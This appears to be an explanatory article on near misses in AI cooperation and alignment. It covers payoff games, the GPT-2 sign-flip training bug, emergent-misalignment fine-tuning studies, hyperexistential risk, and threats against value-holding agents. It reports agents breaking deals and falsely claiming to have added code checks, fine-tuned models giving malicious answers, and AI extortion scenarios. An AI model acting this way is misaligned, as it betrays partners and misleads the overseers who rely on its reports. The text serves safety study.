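# Near misses in cooperation between AI systems and why they can be worse than clean failures

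## What a near miss is and what it is compared with

A near miss in cooperation is an attempt that almost succeeds but goes wrong in its last part. For example, two AI systems might agree to a deal that one of them then fails to keep, or engineers might give an AI system human values with one error in them. In a clean failure, the parties do not cooperate at all, and each falls back on what it can get alone. Several lines of research suggest that a near miss can be worse than a clean failure, even though it comes closer to success. Cooperation depends on such things as shared values, commitments, threats and punishments, which can cause harm that the parties would have avoided by ignoring each other.

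*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), a Stanford University study, reports a small example. Pairs of language-model agents bought materials from a common pool, and each agent had private projects that turned certain mixes of materials into points. Each could send up to five messages before buying, and if their combined orders for any material exceeded the supply, both scored zero. In one round the pool held ten units of stone and ten of wood. One agent offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood, a split worth 9 points to each. The partner, a copy of GPT-5 mini, accepted. When it was time to buy, the proposer recalculated its order. Its private notes mentioned the talk about stone but not the wood it had offered to leave. It calculated that ten units of wood was enough for two runs of its best project, worth 18 points, and ordered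 all ten. With the partner's 2, orders for wood came to 12, so both agents scored zero.

Two agents that could not talk would probably have done badly too. Each agent could have earned 18 points alone, and the pair could earn little more than that together, so the round was among the study's most competitive scenarios. In those scenarios, pairs that could not talk overdrew the pool in roughly four rounds out of five and earned on average 18.0% of the best joint score, against 63.2% for pairs that could talk. The broken deal left the two agents with zero, which is below the average for silent pairs but the same score as in most silent rounds. Zero is the lowest score possible in this game, and a broken deal can do more harm where the rules allow lower scores.

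### Two meanings of the term

Merriam-Webster gives "something that falls just short of success" as one meaning of "near miss". Brian Tomasik uses the term in that sense in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering about AI systems whose values are almost, but not quite, those of humans. A near miss of this kind in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) may lead to great harm. Safety engineers use the term for an accident that nearly happened, and Tomasik calls the alignment sense "sort of the opposite idea".

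The engineers' sense is common in work on AI incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on the reporting of security incidents, uses "near misses" for events that could have caused harm but did not, and treats them as a source of learning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the OECD's related distinction between an AI incident, which leads directly or indirectly to harm such as injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. "Close call" is a clearer name for harm narrowly avoided, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alarm in 1983 to be false, and it leaves "near miss" free for the other sense.

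The term "near miss" is established for values that are almost right. Tomasik refers to a 2014 explanation of it by David Althaus, and the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict lists as an open question whether misaligned AI is more likely to be a "near-miss" or an extreme departure from human goals. The standard example of an extreme departure is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It is indifferent to everything humans care about, and this indifference is the clean failure in the case of values.

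The term "near miss" is used more loosely in work on interaction between agents, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled on a definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists three failure modes and seven risk factors, none of them called a near miss. The closest terms come from *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares in ordinary language and a program then carries out the deals they sign. A "superficial agreement trap" is a consensus that never becomes a valid or delivered commitment. An "execution-binding failure" is a commitment that takes effect but yields little. One agent in the simulation, prompted to reason step by step, reached agreement 75% of the time but ended with 57.1 on the benchmark's index of economic health. Another, which learned from the results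 of its earlier deals, ended with 68.8. Agreement was therefore a poor measure of value in this comparison, which covers only two negotiators and does not show how countries that never negotiate would fare.

Tomasik also defines a "near-miss catastrophe" in general terms, as a case where agent A tries to specify a goal to agent B, a slight change creeps in, and the outcome is worse than if A had specified nothing. Near misses of this kind are worse than clean failures by definition. A neutral definition is better for asking whether near misses are worse. It defines a near miss as an attempt that falls just short of success, and leaves open whether the result is better or worse than a clean failure.

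### Three small games

Much of the theory uses games with two players and a few outcomes. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. It gives each player 1, which is also the most a player can guarantee itself, so it serves as the clean failure. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets only 0.

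Swapping the two lowest payoffs turns the game into Chicken, in which two drivers drive toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver can still guarantee itself 1 by swerving. But here both drivers get their lowest payoff at once, when they crash, and that payoff need not be 0. For a crash between two states or two powerful AI systems, it might be −10 or far lower. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other does not, and each prefers the one in which the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random and sometimes crash.

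In the last game, two agents divide a shared gain. Suppose they can create 6 units together and each gets 1 if they make no deal. Each agent names its demand. If the demands add up to 6 or less, both agents get what they asked for.

| | B demands 2 | B demands 3 | B demands 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A demands 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

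Every split that uses up the 6 units is an equilibrium, and the agents can fail to agree because they aim at different ones. Demands of 3 and 4 miss agreement by only one unit, but the failure is clean because both agents end up exactly where they would have been without talks. Bargaining alone cannot make them worse off here. The missed deal becomes a fight only if something else is added, such as incompatible commitments to punish any refusal.

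A bad deal can also leave an agent worse off than a clean failure. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sets out the standard case, with a buyer who will pay at most b and a seller who will accept no less than s, neither of whom knows the other's limit. If b is at least s, any price between the two leaves both parties no worse off, and they divide a surplus of b − s. If b is below s, no such price exists and the rational outcome is no deal. An agent that closes a deal anyway at a loss has cooperated, but it would have done better with the clean failure of no deal. Delay is less harmful. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, separately measures the share of the possible surplus that agents realise and the share that remains after a penalty for delay. A late deal of that kind still produces a gain, though a smaller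 one.

Researchers still use games this simple to test current systems. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* summarises GT-HarmBench, a benchmark that maps 2,009 high-stakes scenarios onto six games with two choices per player, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results need careful interpretation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that the classic games probably occur in the models' training data, that small changes in wording alter how the models play, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It adds that today's agents are weak strategists, so apparent cooperation may mean only that they failed to see the advantage of defecting. The payoff tables are still valid descriptions of incentives, because these objections concern only what a model's play can prove.

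### Three failure modes and four forms of near miss

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is when agents that share an objective fail to cooperate. In their demonstration, two language models directed cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One model had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if every car follows it, but with the two mixed, the cars failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models that had not been trained on either convention failed in 2 of 40.

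In this taxonomy, conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that lies off the Pareto frontier. An interaction is mixed-motive when the parties' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, and an outcome is off the Pareto frontier when another outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. Conflict includes war, but also mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party gets 1 but would have got 3 if both had cooperated, so a clean failure can count as conflict. Collusion is cooperation that succeeds where it should not, typically in secret and at others' expense, as when firms fix prices.

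These categories depend on the agents' aims, so they don't indicate how close an attempt came to succeeding. Near misses take at least four forms.

An AI system's values can be almost right. The extreme case is a sign flip, an error that makes a system minimise what its designers wanted it to maximise. This error is possible only in a system that has acquired those values.

Parties can almost agree on terms, or agree in words and then fail to act on them. The stone-and-wood round is an example, and so is much of what Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observed in *CooperBench*, where they gave two coding agents one new feature each to add to the same software. In one run, an agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. After the merge, the check was missing, and the partner had relied on the promise. The team reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and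 traced 32% of them to commitments that agents broke or left impossible to verify. Another 42% came from agents that carried on as if their partner's announced work did not exist.

Agents often sustain cooperation by returning favours and punishing defection, but this reciprocity can break down and harm them when one side mistakes an accident for a betrayal. A trace from Yao and colleagues partly fits this pattern. One agent wrote in its private notes that its partner had lied about which material it would buy and could not be trusted. The partner may only have forgotten, but the agent then announced a plan of its own, bought something else, and helped to overdraw the pool.

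Finally, cooperation can work for its members but leave out others whom it affects. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, warn that agents can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. *TradeWar* contains a mild example. When a country grants one supplier 30% of its imports of a product, the other suppliers divide the remaining 70% in proportion to their earlier shares, so a concession to one partner is a loss to the others. This is the loosest use of the term "near miss" among the four forms, because the members may have exactly the deal they wanted. The deal falls short only when judged as cooperation among everyone it affects, and comparing it with a clean failure means looking at each party separately.

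### The break-even condition

Whether an attempt at cooperation is worth the risk depends on four quantities. Let C be the payoff from full cooperation, N the payoff from a clean failure, M the payoff from a near miss, and p the chance of success. Suppose for the moment that every failed attempt is a near miss. An attempt then has the expected payoff pC + (1 − p)M, and staying apart gives N. The attempt pays if

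pC + (1 − p)M > N.

Subtracting M from both sides and dividing by C − M, which is positive, gives the break-even condition:

p > (N − M)/(C − M).

With the Prisoner's Dilemma values C = 3 and N = 1, the required chance of success rises quickly as the near miss gets worse.

| Payoff of a near miss (M) | Chance of success must exceed | Chance of failure must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 2/3 (67%) |
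| −10 | 11/13 (85%) | 2/13 (15%) |
| −100 | 101/103 (98%) | 2/103 (2%) |

If M is above 1, the right-hand side of the condition is negative and any attempt is worthwhile, however likely it is to fall short. This is fairly common. In another round of the Stanford experiment, two agents who both wanted six of the ten units of stone settled on five each without comparing more valuable plans. They left points unclaimed but still did better than the zero they would have scored by overdrawing the pool.

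By this measure, talking was also a good choice in the stone-and-wood deal, even though that round ended badly. In the most competitive scenarios, pairs of the same model that could talk avoided an overdraw in 69.5% of rounds, and in those rounds they earned on average about 91% of the best joint score (63.2 divided by 69.5). With that as C, the silent pairs' 18% as N, and zero as M, the required chance of success is about 20%, far below the 69.5% the agents achieved.

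The result depends heavily on the choice of N. In *CooperBench*, pairs of coding agents using the strongest models tested, which date from 2025, succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Khatua and colleagues also ran pairs that could not exchange messages, and these pairs' success rate did not differ significantly from that of pairs that could. The same attempt can do worse than one alternative and about as well as another, so a claim that a near miss is "worse than not cooperating" is incomplete unless it specifies what the parties would have done instead.

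Estimates of p are beginning to appear for particular settings. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 750 of 1,080 trials between driving agents, or 69.4%, ended in agreement. That rate would be well above the one-third threshold but below the 11/13 threshold. The comparison is only illustrative, because the trials did not use these payoffs and agents that reach an agreement may still fail to carry it out.

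The assumption that every failure is a near miss is too harsh for most situations. Let q be the share of failures that are near misses, and let the rest be clean. The condition becomes

p(C − N) > (1 − p)q(N − M).

The left side is the expected gain from success, and the right side is the expected loss from near misses. At M = −10, if all failures are near misses, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 85%. If only one failure in ten is a near miss, that threshold falls to 11/31, or about 35%.

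Writers often conflate the claim that near misses are worse than clean failures when they happen, which concerns M and N, with the claim that near misses are likely, which concerns p and q. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and a strong case against attempting cooperation needs both. Tomasik takes the severity of some almost-right values very seriously, but thinks it "not obvious" that near misses lead to more suffering overall than systems with alien values or successfully aligned ones.

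The two can even move in opposite directions. In the random equilibrium of Chicken, a driver mixes its choices only if swerving and driving on have the same expected payoff. Let s be the chance that the other driver swerves and K the payoff of a crash. The expected payoff is 3s + (1 − s) for swerving and 5s + K(1 − s) for driving on, and these are equal when s = (1 − K)/(3 − K). With K = 0, each driver swerves a third of the time and they crash in 4 encounters out of 9. With K = −10, each drives on with a chance of only 2/13 (the match with the table above is a coincidence), and they crash in 4 encounters out of 169, about 2.4%. The average payoff rises from about 1.7 to 2.7. The worse crash makes the game safer because both drivers know how bad it would be and swerve more often. An agent that loses track of its own offer doesn't adjust in this way, and there is no obvious reason for its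 mistake to become rarer as the damage grows.

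## The argument that almost-right values are worse than wrong ones

Near misses may be worst, compared with clean failures, when people try to give an AI system their own values. The argument is that a system must somehow represent human values to pursue them. To value one thing is to prefer it to others, so the same representation also ranks the outcomes humans dread, including some they would consider worse than death. A small error can then make the system pursue the outcomes at the bottom of the ranking instead of those at the top. An indifferent system such as the paperclip maximiser may kill everyone, but it has no such ranking, so it has no reason to seek out what people fear most.

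Let V be a function that scores every possible future by human standards, with zero for a future in which everyone is dead. Flipping one sign in a system that maximises V would make it pursue the lowest-scoring future instead, which is far below zero. A paperclip maximiser would probably kill everyone and so end near zero.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik illustrates the argument with two imagined cases in his Reducing Suffering essay. In SignFlip, an AI system represents V perfectly and has instructions to maximise it. A cosmic ray then strikes its memory and changes V to −V. The system fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, which is by definition the worst future available. More precise values make this outcome worse. If V includes concern for insects, for example, the reversed system torments insects too.

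Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would guard against sign flips caused by cosmic rays. He worries slightly more about human sign errors, though developers could guard against them with sanity checks or by having independent teams specify the same values. He also gives a real example from the 2016 US presidential election. An aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into Podesta's account, whereas a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

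In MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask the system to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It fills the reachable universe with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the suffering is a by-product. He considers this case slightly more realistic, though still too simple.

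Two sets of values can be close in code without being close in content. V and −V differ by only a sign, but they rank outcomes in opposite order. Suppose that human values give a weight to each of many features of the world, and that a system with the wrong weights can push the world a fixed distance in the direction it scores highest. The value of the result by human standards is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. An error of 10 degrees loses about 1.5% of the achievable value. At 90 degrees the system does neither good nor harm, and beyond that it makes things worse. A sign flip is an error of 180 degrees, the largest possible. In this model most errors near human values are mild, so the argument depends on errors that, like a sign flip, go past 90 degrees in a single step.

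The picture makes things look better than they are in cases like MisconfiguredMinds, where the system creates new beings in enormous numbers. These beings all share any fault in their design, and a small detail of it can decide whether their lives are worth living.

Tomasik doubts the fourth step, that indifferent systems are safer, for several reasons. A paperclip maximiser might simulate humans or animals in unbearable pain if the simulations helped its calculations, and nothing in its goals would stop it. The system in MisconfiguredMinds might know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies. Other almost-aligned systems might misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned system would. He still thinks that SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it could be bad enough to dominate the comparison even if they are unlikely.

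### The hump-shaped curve

Tomasik plots near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research as a hump-shaped curve, similar to the Laffer curve in economics, which relates tax revenue to tax rates. With no alignment research, developers would build something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk would be close to zero. The risk would be zero with perfect research, because the system's values would be right. It peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak the world is on. Tomasik does not estimate where the peak lies.

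A simple formula, which is not Tomasik's, produces such a curve. Let a, a number from 0 to 1, stand for alignment effort. Suppose a is the chance that a system acquires human values at all, and also the chance that it gets them right if it does. Near-miss risk is then a(1 − a), which peaks at one quarter when a is one half. With the earlier payoffs of 3 for success, 1 for a clean failure and −10 for a near miss, the expected payoff is

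13a² − 11a + 1.

This falls until a reaches about 0.42, then rises, returning to the level of a clean failure only when a reaches 11/13, or about 85%, which matches the break-even condition. The dip is deep because the two chances rise together. It could be much shallower if engineers learned to detect value errors before they learned to instil values.

The vertical axis of Tomasik's curve shows only near-miss risk. It leaves out all other sources of suffering and the happiness an aligned system might create, so Tomasik doesn't conclude that people should do less alignment research. He thinks work aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of alignment research.

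### One in a million

A goal that reduces something already rare has little to gain and a lot to lose from a sign flip. Tomasik makes this point with a rough calculation about suffering. Let S be the most suffering the future could hold, and suppose that by default it will hold a millionth of S. Adding concern for suffering to an AI system's values can at best remove that millionth. If the sign flips, which happens with probability q, the system produces all of S. The expected change in suffering is

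q(S − S/10⁶) − (1 − q)S/10⁶ = (q − 10⁻⁶)S.

Concern for suffering therefore does more harm than good if a flip is likelier than one in a million.

The figure depends on several assumptions. One is that the default future would hold a millionth of the possible suffering, a number Tomasik offers only as an illustration. If it held a thousandth, the threshold would be one in a thousand.

The threshold of 10⁻⁶ also holds only if the flipped system reaches the maximum, S. If it produces only a fraction g of S, the threshold rises to 10⁻⁶/g. For a system that produces a thousandth of S, the threshold is again one in a thousand.

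The probability q must include only the risk that concern for suffering adds, since some risk may exist without it. Tomasik points out that classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, and negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, agree about the worst possible future. A flipped system with classical utilitarian values would therefore be just as bad as a flipped negative utilitarian one, so making its values more suffering-focused would not make a flip any worse.

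Finally, the calculation gives no weight to happiness, and its conclusion depends far more on this moral judgement than on the engineering. Suppose an aligned future would contain as much happiness as a flipped one would contain suffering, and the two count equally. The attempt is then worthwhile unless a flip is about as likely as success, so the threshold rises from one in a million to roughly one in two.

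Nobody in this debate has measured q. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no overall view on whether the risk of near misses makes concern for suffering harmful. He suspects such concern is quite positive among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI system.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to sign flips, set out in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, is to keep the design of an advanced AI system far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of such a fate, meaning any outcome worse than an AI system quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A system that explicitly represents V violates this principle, because its design is very close to that of a system that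 optimises −V. The explicit representation also shows an extortionist what to threaten.

One apparent solution is to give the system the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy that rates some harmless event as the worst thing that can happen. In the Arbital example, the event is the existence of a piece of paper bearing a particular long number. If the sign of U flips, the system covers the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

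The decoy would probably not last. A capable system would reason that these papers are likely to exist only because its own goal singles them out. The best way to prevent them, judged by U, is to remove W from the goals of any successor the system builds, which would leave V unprotected. Developers could instead choose an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would not prevent that event, so the system would have a reason to keep W. Developers would also have to weight W carefully, or the system might neglect V and spend all its effort on the decoy.

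Arbital favours building early systems for limited tasks without a complete account of human values, and especially without the information that identifies fates worse than death. Such a system would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. Reversing the sign of its goal would then make the system seek bad outcomes, but the goal would not distinguish torture from a painless death.

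One drawback of this design, which a reader points out in a comment beneath the page, is that a system that treats all these outcomes alike will have no preference if it has to choose between them, and will not help a severely ill person who begs to die. Another reader doubts that the separation is possible, since learning that someone values freedom from pain involves comparing it with pain. The proposal partly acknowledges this doubt by warning that a simple error might still recover V from labelled examples.

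The principle also depends on how likely the error is. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close in design to one that gives −34, but engineers prevent the error, so nobody worries much about it. Arbital accepts relying on prevention for ordinary catastrophes, because any system powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Far fewer designs lead to fates worse than death, so designers can keep well away from those. Closeness alone does not make such a fate likely, because even a design that violates the principle would need bad luck to produce one.

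### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019 a sign error reached a real training run at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. People read four continuations and picked the best, and the team trained a reward model, r, to predict their choices. It then trained the language model to maximise

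R = r − β log(π/ρ).

Here π is the probability that the new model gives to a text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to ordinary language. The method worked well when the signs were right. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the new model wrote positive-sentiment text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019).

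During one reorganisation of the code, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both flipped, the model pursued low ratings while still writing natural language. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep during training and found the problem only afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues found the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish.

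A clean failure would have produced gibberish. The near miss was worse because the model stayed competent while its aim reversed. The case also fits the proposal for a single "bad" label. Labellers had been instructed to give explicit text especially low ratings, so it became the target once the sign of the reward changed. If explicit text had received the same rating as dull or gloomy text, the reversed reward would not have favoured it over them.

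Some people reply to SignFlip that developers would notice such a gross error. The developers did notice this one, but only at the end of the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have ended the run earlier. Late discovery did little harm because the model could only produce text. If a system could act during training, its developers might not get to inspect it in time. A capable system might understand that its developers had intended the opposite, but that would help only if it cared about their intentions.

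*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* questions an assumption its poster held before reading about the GPT-2 bug, that outcomes worse than death would require a "negative miracle". The bug shows that sign errors can get past competent engineers and that the result can be coherent. But we can't estimate how often this happens from one incident, and this one needed two sign changes to coincide. A sign error elsewhere in a system may just break it. For example, a reversed bonus for exploration would make a system avoid new strategies and perhaps learn nothing.

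### Emergent misalignment

Sign errors are a special case. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, provides a broader test of closeness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and supporting the eradication of humanity. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

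The effect was weaker in models that anyone can download. A version of Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions of Qwen-32B trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or personal finance gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions between 18% and 39% of the time, and incoherent ones less than 1% of the time. The bad behaviour extended beyond the training topic, and 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on extreme sports were not about sport.

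A helpful model and a harmful one can have very similar weights. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues altered a single weight matrix, in layer 24 of a 48-layer model, by adding a rank-1 update, the simplest kind of matrix change. Misaligned answers rose to 9.5% with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the reason inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They argue that the model learned many characters from its original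 training text, some of them bad, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because such a character makes the advice more probable. The model then shows the character's other behaviour as well.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the second step of the argument, since models that learn about people from human writing also learn what people regard as evil.

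The results support the rest of the argument less well. The training data was deliberately bad, so the experiments don't show what happens when an attempt to instil good values narrowly fails. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests. A modest fraction of bad data can therefore matter, though these errors are still large compared with one minus sign.

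The models also did not behave like minimisers of V. A reversed objective would have pushed every answer in the same direction, but most models gave acceptable answers more often than not, even after fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, over 168 prompts outside the training topics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is uneven across questions and partly predictable from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

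Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing whether models with better values end up worse after bad training. They gave the same bad training to ordinary models and to "helpful-only" models, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made the outcome worse, the ordinary models should have ended up more misaligned. Fine-tuning on example answers misaligned both kinds about equally. With reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded bad advice, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned, so safety training seems to have protected the ordinary ones. This counts against the hump-shaped curve for these models, though not decisively, because both kinds had learned about good and evil from the same sort of text. None of these studies tested a model that lacked this knowledge, which would be the counterpart of the paperclip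 maximiser.

Researchers also disagree about how broad and stable the effect is. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues points out that GPT-4o's misalignment rate in the original work was 20% on selected questions but only 5.7% on questions fixed in advance. They argue that bad life advice is a short step from bad medical advice. Turner and colleagues reply that a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin has to generalize quite far to recommend a pyramid scheme.

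Reversing the damage may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it from further bad training. But the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad training could misalign the model again.

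The widest comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covers eight open models and thirteen training datasets. For each of eight bad behaviours, such as deception or discrimination, the team measured how often a model showed the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. It expressed the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

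Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always misbehaves. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models had the lowest averages, but one of them, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.425 on deception despite averaging only 0.079 overall. A model with a low average can therefore still show a large change in a behaviour that is important for cooperation.

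These figures call for some caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method does not alter. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

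All these experiments test near misses in the values of a single model that answers prompts. They don't test near misses in cooperation, because they include no second agent with its own interests that could make a deal with the model or retaliate if the model broke it. A higher rate of deceptive answers might make a model a worse partner, but the experiments don't measure what its partner would lose or what that partner could have earned alone.

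### The Climb to Armageddon

Partial success in AI safety could also make failure worse whatever the system's values are. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument, which they call a climb to Armageddon, in *AI Safety*. They compare safety work to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death.

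The argument has four premises. First, a safety failure will occur, meaning something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. The argument concludes that nobody should provide the safety measures. The philosophers do not extend this to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because sterile instruments do not grow more dangerous and locks do not make burglars more powerful.

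The reply they call Optimism rejects the first premise and holds that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that fewer disasters would not be enough, because the later the first one comes, the more powerful the system will be. They also give reasons to expect safety to fall behind. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI increased safety and danger equally, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happened, the more harm it would do.

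These are reasons to think failure likely, but the argument is much weaker if failure is not certain. Suppose AI will certainly fail without safety work, with damage D₀, and will fail with probability f with it, with greater damage D₁. Leaving aside any benefits of AI, safety work reduces expected damage when

f < D₀/D₁.

The work has to bring the chance of failure below 10% if the later failure would be ten times as bad, and below 50% if it would be twice as bad. The philosophers' first premise puts that chance at 100%, so no safety measure can pass the test.

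Another reply, holism, is that the first failure is the wrong thing to count. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in its favour. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it still saves 2,000 lives. If catastrophe from AI is coming anyway, preventing smaller disasters on the way is worthwhile for the same reason. They respond that it is implausible to be certain of the later disasters, and that losing the village might prompt measures that save the town. Apparent safety might also attract money and bring the final catastrophe sooner. They concede that these cases need careful treatment as a whole.

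Other holists say that a serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each later climb, though they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who expects one bad failure to end all climbing. Still others say that AI's benefits would outweigh even a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the long-term benefits are as speculative as the harms.

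The remaining reply, mitigation, rejects the second premise. People could put a net under the climber to reduce the damage from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system might spread, but doubt such measures would do much against a final catastrophe. Repair is often harder than prevention, and no one can undo deaths. Mitigation might also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, or make its timing more variable, and the extra damage from late failures could exceed the damage avoided in early ones.

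They make an exception for measures that both prevent and soften a fall. Handles fixed to the rock make the climb easier, and the climber can also grab them on the way down. She may fall from higher up and still be hurt less badly on average, so the handles could be a good idea even if she is bound to fall.

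## Models of threats against an agent that holds human values

An AI system with exactly the right values can still lead to what people fear most if another agent threatens people to extort it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an AI system that controls money and has inferred what people want. A second system that wants the money could threaten to do whatever most effectively violates human preferences, such as killing people. Threats against a paperclip maximiser would target paperclips instead, and people would lose nothing if the threatener carried them out. In this near miss, developers get the system's values right but leave it open to extortion by anyone who knows those values.

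### Demand, refusal and execution

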